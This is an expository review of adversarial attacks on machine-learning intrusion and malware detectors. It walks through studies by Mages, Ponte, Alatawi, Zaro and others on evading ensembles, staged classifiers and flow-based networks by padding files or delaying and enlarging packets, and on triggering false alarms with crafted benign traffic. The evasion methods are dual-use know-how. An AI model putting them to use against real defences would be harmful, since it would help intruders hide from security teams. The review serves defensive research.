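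Majority voting should lower the success rate of weak attacks and raise that of strong ones. If an attack fools each of nine independent detectors 30% of the time, it fools the majority about 10% of the time. If it fools each of them 85% of the time, it fools the majority more than 99% of the time. Alatawi's results show the same pattern: the ensembles cut the success rates of two of the weaker methods to 9% and 13%, while the two strongest succeeded 95% and 98% of the time.

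One ensemble of LGBM models did much better. Alatawi trained it on data that included altered flows, a technique known as adversarial training, and the average success rate of the altered attacks fell to 3%. Seven of the eight attack methods failed completely, and the other succeeded 27% of the time.

Most of this improvement probably came from adversarial training rather than from combining models. A single LGBM model with adversarial training scored 0.95 and the ensemble scored 0.98 on an index from 0 to 1 that rewards accuracy and penalises successful evasion. All members of the ensemble used the same algorithm, so the result is weak evidence that diversity among detectors helps.

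The test also favoured the defender, because the altered flows came from the same eight methods and the same surrogate as those in the training data, and no attacker searched for changes that would evade the new ensemble itself. It favoured the attacker in one respect, since the changes were made directly to features and nobody had to produce working traffic. The ensemble's balanced accuracy of 98%, an average over normal, attack and altered flows, is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 2%, which would give the network in the worked example 20,000 false alarms a day.

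### Stages that stop early

Another September 2026 study, *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026), compared 37 versions of a system that classifies program files in stages. The study concerns malware files rather than intrusions, so its numbers do not apply to network traffic, but the stages follow the same Boolean logic as the chains above.

The first stage compares a file with known signatures. The second applies a learned model to the file's contents without running the file (static analysis), and the third runs the file in an emulator and examines its behaviour (dynamic analysis). In the standard version, a file that neither of the first two stages flags goes on to the third, unless it is on an allowlist of known harmless files. The system therefore flags a file that is not on the allowlist if any of the three stages flags it.

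This is slow because almost every harmless file has to go through the emulator. The standard version took at least four seconds per file on average. In the other 36 versions, the examination ended early if the static model's score indicated with enough confidence that the file was benign, which made most of them about ten times faster. This adds an AND to the rule, because the dynamic model could raise an alarm only if the static model had not already cleared the file. An attacker who gets the static model's score low enough therefore avoids the dynamic model.

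To test robustness, Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malware files by padding them or inserting content from harmless programs, without changing their behaviour. They modelled four attackers with different knowledge of the first two stages, and counted an attack as successful if any altered copy of a file got through. The standard version was the most robust against almost all the attackers.

Some of the faster versions also trained their later stages on less data, which could itself have made them less robust. But one group used the same trained models as the standard version and differed only in its early exit, and it was also less robust overall. Even among the versions that trained all their learned stages on less data, though, the best setting lost less than 10% of the standard version's detection rate on average. The fastest version to train had a detection rate of about 96% on unaltered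 files, but its dynamic stage stopped almost no attacks that got past the first two stages.

The signatures show how adding a different kind of detector can help. In the standard version, they stopped about 75% of the altered files when the attacker had a copy of the static model but did not know the signatures. When the attacker knew the signatures and avoided them, that share fell to about 25%. Much of the protection therefore depended on the attacker not knowing the signatures, and it would be unwise to count on them staying secret.

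None of the attackers tried to fool the dynamic model or queried the whole system to search for files that would evade it, because the available tools were unsuitable and each query would have taken several seconds. The standard version relies most on the dynamic stage, so its lead over the faster versions might shrink if an attacker could also disguise a program's behaviour. The attacks also slowed the system, since the altered files were larger and more of them reached the emulator. Ponte and colleagues plan to investigate whether an adversary could deliberately overload the last stage this way.

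## A four-part detector under attack, step by step

Mages and colleagues attacked a network detector made of a blocklist, an allowlist and two neural networks. They altered both attacks and benign traffic and measured the effect on each part and on the final decision. This separates the damage to the individual detectors from the damage added by the rule that combines their outputs.

### The four parts and their rule

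The detector raises an alarm when C1 AND (C2 OR (C3 AND C4)) is true. C1 is the allowlist, which outputs "yes" for every flow that does not match it, so a match prevents any alarm. C2 is the blocklist, C3 is the main detector and C4 is a false-alarm filter. A flow on neither list raises an alarm only if both C3 and C4 flag it.

C3 is a recurrent neural network that reads a flow packet by packet and keeps a running memory of what it has read. Hartl, Bachl and colleagues trained it for an earlier study, *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019). It receives 15 values for each packet: the two port numbers, the protocol, the packet's length, the gap since the previous packet, the direction and nine control flags.

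C4 is a simpler network without a memory. It receives 40 numbers that summarise the whole flow, such as the smallest, largest and average packet length in each direction. All of these can be calculated from the packet values that C3 receives, so C4 gets no information that C3 doesn't already have.

To make the two lists, Mages and colleagues trained a decision tree on the same 40 numbers. They kept only rules that matched at least 100 flows in a separate dataset and were wrong less than 0.01% of the time. This gave them 16 rules for the allowlist and 10 for the blocklist.

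The traffic came from CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded on a test network with simulated users and attackers. About 25% of the flows are attacks, far more than on a real network, so the researchers recalculated their results for a base rate of one in 100,000. The worked example uses the same rate, with ten attacks among a million daily flows.

### Performance on unaltered traffic

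The thresholds of C3 and C4 were tuned together, because the best threshold for a detector on its own may not be the best in combination. Under an AND rule, each network can be more lenient than it would be alone, since the other removes many of its false alarms. On the tuning data, the best pair of thresholds gave a C_ID (the share of uncertainty about attacks that the output removes) of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the better network alone.

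On the test data, C3 removed 0.630 of the uncertainty at its new threshold. C4 added 0.180, the blocklist 0.016 and the allowlist 0.0004, so the four outputs together removed about 0.826. The rule lost 0.125 of this when it reduced them to one decision, leaving a C_ID of 0.701.

No other rule would have done much better on this traffic. The best one, chosen afterwards, had a C_ID of 0.717. It never raises an alarm unless C4 does, even for a flow on the blocklist.

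Mages and colleagues report the system's results mainly as C_ID, but their figures also imply approximate error rates. On the network in the worked example, the intact system would each day catch eight or nine of the ten attacks and raise 10 to 25 false alarms. About a third of its alarms would be real, which is very good at such a low base rate.

### How the attacker searched for changes

The attacker knew both networks completely and could only delay or enlarge packets that it sent itself, using up to 25% more time and bandwidth. For each attack flow, the search looked for the altered version that minimised this sum:

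max(s₃ − v₃, 0) + max(s₄ − v₄, 0) + a·Δt + b·Δs

Here s₃ and s₄ are the raw scores that C3 and C4 give the altered flow, and v₃ and v₄ are targets just below their thresholds. The first two terms measure how far each score is above its target, and each becomes zero once its score reaches the target. Δt and Δs are the added time and size, and the weights a and b penalize large changes. For benign flows, the search reversed the first two terms to push both scores just above the thresholds.

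This attack is a version of the Carlini–Wagner method, a gradient search. Hartl and colleagues had already used it against C3 and found evasive versions of about 80% of attack flows. Mages and colleagues extended it to both networks and applied it to every flow in the test set. The search did not account for the two lists.

### What happened to each part

The table gives the results for each part alone. In the altered rows, the attacker has changed every flow, both attack and benign. The last column gives the average number of alarms an analyst would have to open to find one attack flow, calculated from precision.

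| Part | Traffic | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | C_ID | Alarms per real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, allowlist | Original | 99.998% | 91.68% | 0.001% | 0.007 | 92,000 |
| C1, allowlist | Altered | 94.54% | 90.02% | 0.001% | 0.001 | 95,000 |
| C2, blocklist | Original | 25.30% | 0.001% | 19.55% | 0.184 | 5 |
| C2, blocklist | Altered | 19.72% | 0.057% | 0.343% | 0.078 | 290 |
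| C3, recurrent network | Original | 95.94% | 0.022% | 4.16% | 0.630 | 24 |
| C3, recurrent network | Altered | 14.21% | 0.808% | 0.018% | 0.023 | 5,700 |
| C4, false-alarm filter | Original | 84.39% | 0.007% | 11.48% | 0.611 | 9 |
| C4, false-alarm filter | Altered | 97.58% | 6.58% | 0.015% | 0.203 | 6,700 |

The two networks failed in opposite ways. In the worked example, C3 would go from catching nearly all ten attacks a day to catching one or two. C4 would catch slightly more attacks than before, but its false alarms would rise from about 70 a day to about 66,000.

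C3's failure is surprising because its accuracy hardly depended on the features that the attacker changed. When Hartl and colleagues withheld the gaps between packets from a specially trained version of the network, its accuracy did not fall. Withholding packet length lowered it by 0.1 percentage points. The network could recognise the attacks in ordinary traffic from other features, but its score still depended on timing and size, so the attacker could change the score by altering them. A feature's contribution to accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether an attacker can exploit it.

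C4's summaries gave the attacker less influence over its input. If an attacker delays one packet in a flow of 40, C3 receives a changed value at that point, while the average gap in C4's summaries changes by only about a fortieth of the delay. Mages and colleagues expected this to make C4 harder to evade. It does not explain why C4 was so easy to trigger with benign flows, and they give no reason for that.

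The lists also got worse, although the attack did not target them. The allowlist cleared 0.002% of attacks in the original traffic, but 5.5% of the altered ones. The rule lets the allowlist override the other parts, so the system missed every attack the allowlist cleared.

### How the fixed rule wasted information

In the first case, the attacker alters all its attacks but leaves benign traffic alone, and the system's C_ID falls from 0.701 to 0.24. A different rule would have given 0.74 from the same four outputs, slightly more than before the attack.

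Most of that information was in C4. It caught 97.58% of the altered attacks, and its false-alarm rate on unaltered benign traffic was still 0.007%. These two rates give a C_ID of about 0.74. Each day, a defender who ignored the other three parts would have caught nearly all ten attacks, with about 70 false alarms.

The fixed rule acted on an alarm from C4 only if C3 confirmed it, and C3 now did so for at most 14% of attacks. With the blocklist's 20%, the system could catch at most 34%, or about three of the ten daily attacks. The blocklist, the simplest of the parts that detect attacks, must have caught most of the attacks that the system still stopped. C4 could have replaced C3, but the rule didn't allow it to act alone.

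The next table adds the case where the attacker also alters all benign traffic. The last two columns give rough values for the fixed rule, inferred from the published figures.

| Altered traffic | C_ID, fixed rule | C_ID, best rule chosen afterwards | Attacks caught, out of ten | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.701 | 0.717 | 8–9 | 10–25 |
| All attacks | 0.24 | 0.74 | 3 | 10–25 |
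| All attacks and all benign flows | 0.101 | 0.206 | 3 | About 3,000 |

In the last case, a better rule could still double the C_ID, but I would not conclude that it would help the analysts.

C4 alone reaches a C_ID of 0.203 in this case, almost as high as the best rule, but it raises about 66,000 false alarms a day. The fixed rule has half the C_ID and catches only a third of the attacks, but about one in 1,000 of its alarms is real, compared with one in 6,700 for C4. A team that can check a few hundred alarms a day would get little from either.

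The outputs together held more information than any yes/no rule could preserve. When all traffic was altered, the blocklist had a C_ID of 0.078 alone but, through synergy, added 0.137 to what C3 and C4 provided. The outputs together must therefore have carried at least 0.34, while the best yes/no rule kept 0.206. Ranking the alarms by their combination of outputs would preserve more of that information.

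Mages and colleagues conclude that adjusting the rule during operation, using feedback on false alarms, might make the system more robust than any of its parts. Their results also show the risk of doing this. If the defender responds to the evasion of C3 by relying on C4, the attacker can switch to benign flows that trigger C4, causing false alarms that the AND rule had mostly been suppressing.

### How much benign traffic the attacker needs

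An attacker who controls all benign traffic is an extreme assumption, since ordinary users and programs produce most of it. The researchers also tested attackers who controlled 1% and 10%, and found that even a small share greatly reduced the system's precision. In the abstract of a 2021 presentation of the work, Mages and colleagues had made the stronger claim that a small fraction could make a detector ineffective.

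As a rough estimate from the implied error rates, about 0.3% of altered benign flows set off the whole system. If the attacker alters 1% of benign traffic, or 10,000 flows a day, that adds around 30 false alarms. If the attacks themselves are unaltered, precision would fall from about a third to about 15%. If the attacker altered 10% of benign traffic instead, precision would be between 2% and 3%. A drop to 15% is serious, but many security teams could still work with that precision.

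However, this calculation assumes that the attacker alters benign flows at random and sends them all, including the 99.7% that fail. An attacker with a copy of the system could test the flows first and send only those that raise an alarm. Sending 10,000 of these flows a day would cause up to 10,000 false alarms, and precision would fall below 0.1%. Mages and colleagues mention that selecting flows would amplify their results, but they did not measure the effect. The stronger claim in the 2021 abstract is therefore plausible for an attacker who selects flows, but the measured results support a weaker claim.

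The conclusion that the system and its parts may be "practically unusable" depends heavily on these false alarms. When the attacker alters only attacks, the system misses about two-thirds of them but raises only three to eight false alarms for each one it catches, so an organisation with no better detector would probably keep it. When the attacker alters all traffic, the system raises about a thousand false alarms for each attack it catches, and few organisations could use it.

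### Whether a robust detector was possible

An attack can succeed because the features do not separate attacks from benign traffic, or because the detectors use the features badly. Mages and colleagues investigated which explanation applied here by calculating how well an ideally robust detector could do on the same test data.

Two flows counted as indistinguishable if they matched in everything except timing and packet size. The attacker could change only those two features, so all altered versions of a flow counted as the same flow. The remaining features removed at least 99.1% of the uncertainty about which flows were attacks, compared with at least 99.98% when exact timing and sizes were included. The attacker's changes therefore destroyed almost none of the necessary information, and the failure came from the detectors and their rule.

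This result shows only that few attack flows in the test set are identical to a benign flow once timing and size are removed. Each flow's description still includes the flags of every packet and the source port, which the sender's computer often picks more or less arbitrarily. Flows can easily differ in these details for reasons unrelated to attacks. A detector with a perfect list of these flows could separate them, but a detector might not be able to learn to do so on new traffic.

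Hartl and colleagues retrained their recurrent network without packet sizes or the gaps between packets, which left this attacker nothing to change. The network still classified 99.3% of flows correctly, compared with 99.7% before. A learned detector can therefore resist these particular changes and remain accurate on this dataset. But it may still not be useful at a base rate of one in 100,000, because the share of wrong answers more than doubled. If only a seventh of those errors were false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.13%, or 1,300 false alarms a day in the worked example.

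### Problems with the data

Faults in CIC-IDS2017 affect the experiment to different degrees. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the recorded traffic and the software that turned it into flows, and had to rebuild or relabel more than 20% of the flows. The software ended connections too early, so their last few packets became separate, meaningless flows with the same labels. These fragments made up about a quarter of the dataset.

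The labels were also too broad. The dataset's creators labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between an attacker and a victim during a certain period, even if the attacker sent no data in it. Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows and removed those in which the attacker sent no data, which left only 151 of the 1,507 flows labelled as password guessing against a website.

Some of these errors probably did not reach the experiment, because Hartl and colleagues appear to have extracted their own flows from the recordings. Their version has tens of thousands of flows from an attack called Infiltration (3.3% of more than two million), while the version that Engelen and colleagues examined has 36. The labels that Hartl and colleagues used could still be wrong, though.

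Errors in the recordings are harder to avoid. One of the simulated attacks, DoS Hulk, should overwhelm a web server by keeping connections open. Engelen and colleagues found that the tool sent requests to close them instead, which made the attack ineffective. DoS Hulk accounts for about 40% of the attack flows in the version that Hartl and colleagues used. Testing whether these attacks still work when delayed makes little sense, because the original attack did not work. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* also reports duplicated packets and packets in the wrong order, which could distort the gaps between packets, one of the two things the attacker changed.

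The detectors may also have learned to rely on shortcuts in the data. In the original dataset, a classifier that Engelen and colleagues trained recognised botnet traffic by the signs of failed connections rather than by anything the botnet did. For a similar reason, they advise leaving out the source port, which both C3 and C4 received. A detector that relies on such shortcuts can score very well in a test and still be easy to fool, or fail on another network even when no one is trying to fool it. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extended the examination of errors to the dataset's 2018 successor, so switching to the newer version would not avoid the problem.

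### From one attack in four to one in 100,000

Recalculating the results for a lower base rate assumes that the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Mages and colleagues point out that this requires the mix of attacks to stay the same too, and the attacks not to affect the features of other flows. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. Denial-of-service attacks make up nearly 60% of the attack flows here, but a network with only ten attack flows a day is not under a denial-of-service flood. Those ten flows might be mostly password guessing and remote control, for which the detectors' rates could be quite different.

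The very low false-alarm rates are also uncertain because they come from so few errors. The test set contained somewhat more than 300,000 benign flows, so the blocklist's false-alarm rate of 0.001% corresponds to three or four flows, and C4's rate of 0.007% to between 20 and 30. A few mislabeled flows could noticeably change the blocklist's precision.

These uncertainties matter most for the system's performance before the attack. They cannot plausibly explain the large changes afterwards, such as the fall in C3's detection rate from 96% to 14% or the roughly thousandfold rise in C4's false-alarm rate. The experiment is good evidence that small changes in timing and size can badly damage these detectors, but much weaker evidence about how many alarms an analyst on another network would see. The researchers do not expect the results to carry over to other networks or later traffic.

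### Why the result could be better or worse

The thresholds, which stayed fixed during the attack, probably made C3 easier to evade. When Hartl and colleagues attacked it, they could not reduce its detection rate on one kind of port scan below 66%. These scans make up about 27% of the attack flows, so catching two-thirds of them would have given C3 an overall detection rate of about 18%. In the later experiment it caught only 14% of all attacks, probably because the threshold was higher there, to suit the low base rate, and the attacker did not have to lower the score as far.

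A defender might reduce the false alarms by raising C4's threshold slightly, because the search was designed to push benign flows only just above it. An attacker who knew about the change could aim higher, but this would take more time or bandwidth. Random delays on a real network could also undo some of the attacker's changes, since the altered flows were meant to end up so close to the threshold. Hartl and colleagues had left a small safety margin for such delays. Mages and colleagues suggest simulating these disturbances but did not do so in their example.

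In other respects, the attack was weaker than it could have been. The attacker tried to fool both networks, although evading either one is enough under the AND rule. The attacker could instead have focused on avoiding the blocklist, which caught most of the attacks that the system still detected. If every attack had evaded the blocklist, the system's detection rate would have been at most 14%. The search also made some attacks easier for C4 to detect. An attacker with a copy of C4 could have left those flows unchanged whenever C4 missed the original.

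The measured damage is a lower bound for an attacker with the same knowledge and budget, because another search method might find changes that this one missed. An attacker who can do more than delay and enlarge packets has more options, while one who knows less about the system may achieve less. Mages and colleagues describe their detectors, data and attack as simple examples for demonstrating a method of analysis.

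### Later work

The experiment appears to have no published replication, so its numbers still rest on one system and one dataset. The researchers planned to analyse more datasets and models, and wanted better tools for separating redundancy from synergy. Mages, Anastasiadi and Rohner worked on the mathematical side of that problem in *Non-Negative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*.

Rohner also worked on a practical project with the company Scaleout Systems. According to Uppsala University's *Collaboration on cyberattacks provides lessons on cyberdefence* (2024), organisations such as hospitals and banks would train detection models on their own data and combine the models without sharing the data. Rohner hoped the team could use the combined model's knowledge of many attacks to simulate variations and prepare detectors for them.

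## How much depends on what the adversary is assumed to be able to do

The attacker in the four-part experiment had complete copies of both neural networks. Other studies let the attacker send a detector unlimited test traffic without anyone noticing, or change features that depend on the victim's replies. If real intruders can do none of this, the damage in these experiments is a poor guide to how detectors perform in ordinary use.

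### Five kinds of power over a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues turned this objection into a checklist. They assume an attacker who already controls at least one machine inside the network and wants to stay unnoticed, and they consider how much power that attacker could have over five parts of the detection system.

| Power | What it gives the attacker | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reading the data allows a copy of the detector; writing to it allows poisoning | Unlikely, especially if a vendor holds the data |
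| Feature set | Knowledge of what the detector measures | Partial knowledge is likely, full knowledge is not |
| Detection model | Knowledge of the learned boundary | Unlikely |
| Oracle | Feedback on test traffic | Possible, but usually limited |
| Manipulation depth | Changes to real traffic, or directly to feature values | Changes to traffic are realistic, direct changes to features are not |

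An organisation normally runs the detector on a well-protected machine that few others can contact. An attacker who took over that machine would have little reason to make small changes to packet sizes, since they could reach their goals more directly. An attacker can more easily guess which features the detector uses, because most detectors that classify flows use similar measurements, such as duration and bytes sent. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that a skilled attacker would know nothing about these features.

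An attacker who uses the target's detector as an oracle has to send few queries and spread them over days or weeks, because each query sends more unusual traffic through a network that other defences also watch. The attacker also has to learn whether the detector flagged each query. Automatic blocking would reveal this, as would access to the administrator's console, but the console is hard to reach. The attacker could instead buy the same commercial product and test it privately, which requires finding out which product the target uses and imitating the target's network.

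By this standard, most of the research looked unrealistic. Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed attacks published up to March 2021, and only five of their 38 entries altered traffic rather than features. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023) found a similar gap in *SoK: Realistic Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Intelligent Network Intrusion Detection*. Of the 26 search methods they compared, five could potentially respect the constraints of network traffic. Only two of those five work with the detector's verdict alone, without a score or a gradient, and both need many queries and knowledge of the features.

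elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks Practicality in Networks*, arranged the obstacles as an attack tree, a diagram that splits an attacker's goal into the conditions for reaching it. The attacker can alter either features or packets. Altering packets requires access to them, a connection that still works, an attack that still does harm, and a way to work backwards from the desired features to the packets. This last condition requires knowing the features and having up-to-date knowledge of the model, which the attacker would have to get from an insider or through queries. The attacker needs all of these conditions at once, so one that cannot be met closes the whole branch.

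The tree is a good list of what can go wrong for an attacker, but it makes evasion look harder than it is. An attacker does not always need current knowledge of the model, because changes developed against a surrogate model can also evade the real detector, as they often did in Alatawi's experiments.

### What daily retraining does to a prepared attack

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested what happens when the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Many organisations would retrain a learned detector regularly to keep up with changes in normal traffic, and each retraining moves the boundary that the attacker has studied.

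They trained three detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor to the dataset in the four-part experiment: a plain neural network, a convolutional neural network (which looks for local patterns in its input) and a support vector machine (here one with a flat boundary). Each day they retrained the detectors on a random sample of all the data so far. The attacker knew everything about the first day's detectors and used that knowledge to attack on the same day, one day later and two days later. The table gives the detectors' accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps along the gradient.

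| Detector | No attack | Current knowledge | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Support vector machine | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Two other gradient attacks gave broadly similar results. The retraining data contained no altered attacks, so the defender gained this protection without preparing for an adversary.

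Accuracy alone does not show which errors the attack caused, because the researchers altered benign flows as well as attacks. The plain network mostly missed attacks. Its detection rate fell to 50%, then recovered to 90% after one day. The convolutional network still caught 92% of attacks on the first day, but the published figures imply that it raised alarms on about 75% of benign flows. After two days, its false alarm rate was still about 4%, which would mean 40,000 false alarms a day in the worked example if an adversary altered all benign traffic. A detector can therefore still be unusable after its accuracy recovers to 97%.

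The support vector machine's complete recovery is puzzling, because retraining on a sample that includes the earlier data should leave a flat boundary in roughly the same place, and the old attack should therefore keep some of its effect. The days in this dataset may differ much more than ordinary working days do. If so, daily retraining on a real network would change the detector less and protect it less.

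The attacker in this experiment also did not plan for retraining. elShehaby and Matrawy explain the recovery by noting that altered attacks usually end up just past the boundary, so a small shift in the boundary exposes them. An attacker who expected this could aim further past it, though that would require a larger change to the attack. The experiment is good evidence that outdated knowledge becomes less useful, but not that an attacker who plans for retraining would fail. Retraining also needs fresh labelled data, which is expensive, and can give an intruder a way to influence the detector.

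### The same detectors against altered and new attacks

A threat model also has to limit which features the attacker can change. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026), a preprint, tests detectors against an attacker with generous access but restricted control over the traffic. It compares how well the detectors withstand altered attacks with how well they detect new ones, using the same data, models and false-alarm rate.

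Zaro used Liu, Engelen and colleagues' corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and removed duplicates, addresses and port numbers, which left about 1.7 million flows with 82 features each. The four detectors were Random Forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees; a convolutional network; and FT-Transformer, a neural network that weighs features against one another. Zaro set each detector's threshold so that it falsely flagged 1% of benign flows, and repeated the main experiment with five random seeds, which changed the data samples and the models' starting points.

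The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features. These cover what the attacker's own machine sends and when, plus some totals for the whole flow. The attacker could not change the victim's replies, the protocol or the control flags. A typical feature could change by a factor of about 1.9 at the moderate budget and about 5 at the large one.

Zaro tried several search methods. Some used a surrogate model, and some used the neural networks' own gradients. Another changed one feature at a time and kept each change that lowered the detector's score. For the tree-based detectors, Zaro also tried values on either side of the points where the trees split. The table gives detection under the most successful attack in each case, next to average detection for attack families that Zaro left out of training.

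| Test | Random Forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, unaltered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Known attacks, altered within the moderate budget | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Known attacks, altered within the large budget | 99.3% | 99.2% | 18.7% | 66.7% |
| New attack families, unaltered | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

A failed search does not prove that no evasion exists, so Zaro also ran an exact solver against the tree-based detectors. For a sample of up to 200 flows per attack family in each run, the solver either found a permitted change that evaded the detector or proved that there was none. At the moderate budget, at least 99.8% of the sampled flows had no evasion against Random Forest, and practically none had one against XGBoost. At the large budget, the share with no evasion was still at least 98.8% for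 Random Forest and 99.3% for XGBoost.

This is much stronger evidence of robustness than most studies offer, but it depends on the list of 42 features. Zaro suggests, without having checked, that the trees may rely heavily on the victim's replies and the control flags, which this attacker could not change. That restriction makes sense when the attacker connects to someone else's server. But when an infected computer reports to the attacker's own server, the attacker controls both ends and can change the replies too.

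Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows could not have existed, because they broke a basic relation between features, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. When Zaro repeated most of the attacks with those relations enforced, the results hardly changed. However, nobody turned the altered flows into real packets, so the experiment doesn't show whether the successful evasions would work on a network.

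### Why robustness does not carry over to new attacks

To test detection of new attacks, Zaro removed one attack family at a time from the training data, retrained the detectors and measured how many of that family's flows they caught.

| Family left out of training | Random Forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
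| Distributed denial of service (DDoS) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |

An altered attack stays close to an attack the detector has learned, while a new one may be far from all of them. Suppose benign flows have a mean packet size near 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all known attacks have one near 0.9. A detector that raises an alarm above 0.5 separates them. An attacker who can lower a known attack's mean packet size by only 0.2 gets it to about 0.7, which still raises an alarm. But a new attack with ordinary packet sizes and strange gaps between packets goes undetected, because packet size was enough to separate the training data and the detector never learned to use the gaps.

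All four detectors caught distributed denial of service when it was left out of the training data, probably because it resembles ordinary denial of service, which was still included. The resemblance did not help the neural networks when ordinary denial of service was left out instead.

Detection rates also varied widely with the random seed. FT-Transformer caught 88% of botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. Random Forest caught more than 80% of port scans with two seeds and about a quarter with the other three. Whether an organisation's detector recognises a new attack may therefore depend on which ordinary flows were in its training sample. The botnet and web-attack figures are especially uncertain because they rest on only 221 and 32 test flows per seed, respectively.

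Robustness was not much use for ranking the detectors either. Sorting by it correctly put the two tree-based models above the two neural networks, but Random Forest and XGBoost were equally robust even though Random Forest caught almost twice the share of new attacks that XGBoost did.

Zaro trained two anomaly detectors on benign traffic alone and gave them the same 1% false-alarm rate. They caught on average 10.5% and 4.6% of the new attacks, fewer than any of the four trained classifiers. Both usually ranked attacks as more unusual than most benign flows, but an attack raised an alarm only if it ranked as more unusual than 99% of benign traffic, which contains many odd but harmless flows. This is a serious problem for the claim that anomaly detection finds unknown threats, though results from two simple detectors are not enough to settle whether it does.

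The gap between robustness and the detection of new attacks also appeared in two further checks. In one, Zaro trained three of the detectors on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic. In the other, Zaro ran the same three on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three seeds. In the second check, Random Forest caught 83.3% of new attacks on average, XGBoost 71.0% and the convolutional network 28.5%, while all three caught more than 96% of altered ones. The size of the gap depends on the data, but in every run the detectors caught a larger share of altered attacks than of new ones.

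### What a 1% false-alarm rate costs

None of these detectors would be useful on the network in the worked example, even without an adversary. A 1% false-alarm rate there means about 10,000 false alarms a day, so even if a detector caught all ten attacks, only one alarm in a thousand would be real. When Zaro set the threshold on earlier traffic and measured false alarms on later traffic, the rate rose to 1.4% to 1.6%, which would add 4,000 to 6,000 false alarms a day.

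A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but make evasion easier, so the robustness figures would no longer apply. Zaro's data also had too few benign flows to set a much stricter threshold. The thresholds were based on 20,000 benign flows, so a 1% false-alarm rate corresponds to 200 flows. For half the alarms in the worked example to be real, the rate would have to be 0.001%, which corresponds to a fifth of one flow.

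This may explain part of the contrast with Mages and colleagues, whose recurrent network caught only 14% of altered attacks in recordings from the same original dataset. Its false-alarm rate was 0.022%, about 45 times lower than Zaro's. It also processed each packet separately, while Zaro's detectors used summaries of whole flows, which are harder for an attacker to change. The two studies differ in too many ways for either to refute the other.

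Zaro's attacker altered attack traffic but not benign traffic, so the results do not show whether the tree-based detectors would resist an adversary who wants to cause false alarms. The false-alarm filter in the four-part system withstood altered attacks but not altered benign flows.

### Why secrecy and query limits are weak guarantees

Some attacks need few of the abilities that the critics call unrealistic. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward in which the attacker had no training data, no copy of the detector and no feedback. The attacker knew only some of the features the detector used, and changed them by altering the contents of real packets. The detection rate fell from 99.9% to 70%. At that rate, the defender in the worked example would miss three of the ten daily attacks.

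An attacker who gets a little feedback from the detector can do much more. In another example from Apruzzese and colleagues, Wu and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to add redundant data to botnet traffic. The altered traffic evaded the detector in almost 80% of cases. The program needed only a few dozen queries, which Apruzzese and colleagues think would probably not prompt anyone to investigate the infected machines.

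Keeping a detector's workings secret doesn't protect it if attackers can get a copy. In 2016, Liang and colleagues studied the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which anyone could download and test without limit. They worked out which algorithm and features it used, then disguised a malicious page so that its phishing score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. A network detector is harder to obtain, but an attacker may be one of a commercial product's many customers.

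Insiders are another weakness of a defence that relies on secrecy. *Penetrating the Power Grid*, by Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek, applies the same five powers to an electricity network and assumes the attacker is an insider with administrative rights. Its list of possible insiders also includes engineers, people with access to the office network and outside maintenance firms. The defender has to trust all of these people, as well as anyone who steals their passwords.

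Limits on queries offer some protection. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) points out that an attacker who knows less has to interact more, and cites Blacklight as a defence. Blacklight looks for the many similar inputs that such an attacker sends, and often detects the attack within a handful of queries. Detecting such queries may be harder on a network, where harmless traffic is also repetitive. When Zaro removed addresses and ports from the flows in CIC-IDS2017, about 18% of the flows were exact duplicates of others.

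A patient intruder can also spread the queries out. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report on the security firm's investigations during 2025, gives a median dwell time of 14 days, meaning how long an intruder was present before anyone noticed. For espionage and for North Koreans who obtained IT jobs under false pretences, the median was 122 days. Fifty queries over 14 days is about one every seven hours, and over 122 days it is fewer than one every two days. Daily retraining would hinder such a slow search, since each answer would come from a slightly different detector. But the attacker does not need to map the boundary precisely if they can tolerate a larger change.

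### What intruders do instead

Attackers may be able to evade a learned detector, but this does not mean that many try. elShehaby and Matrawy cite a 2022 paper, by Apruzzese and other researchers from universities and industry, whose title quotes the view that "real attackers don't compute gradients". The researchers could not identify a single real attacker who had done so, and they argue that simpler methods work well enough.

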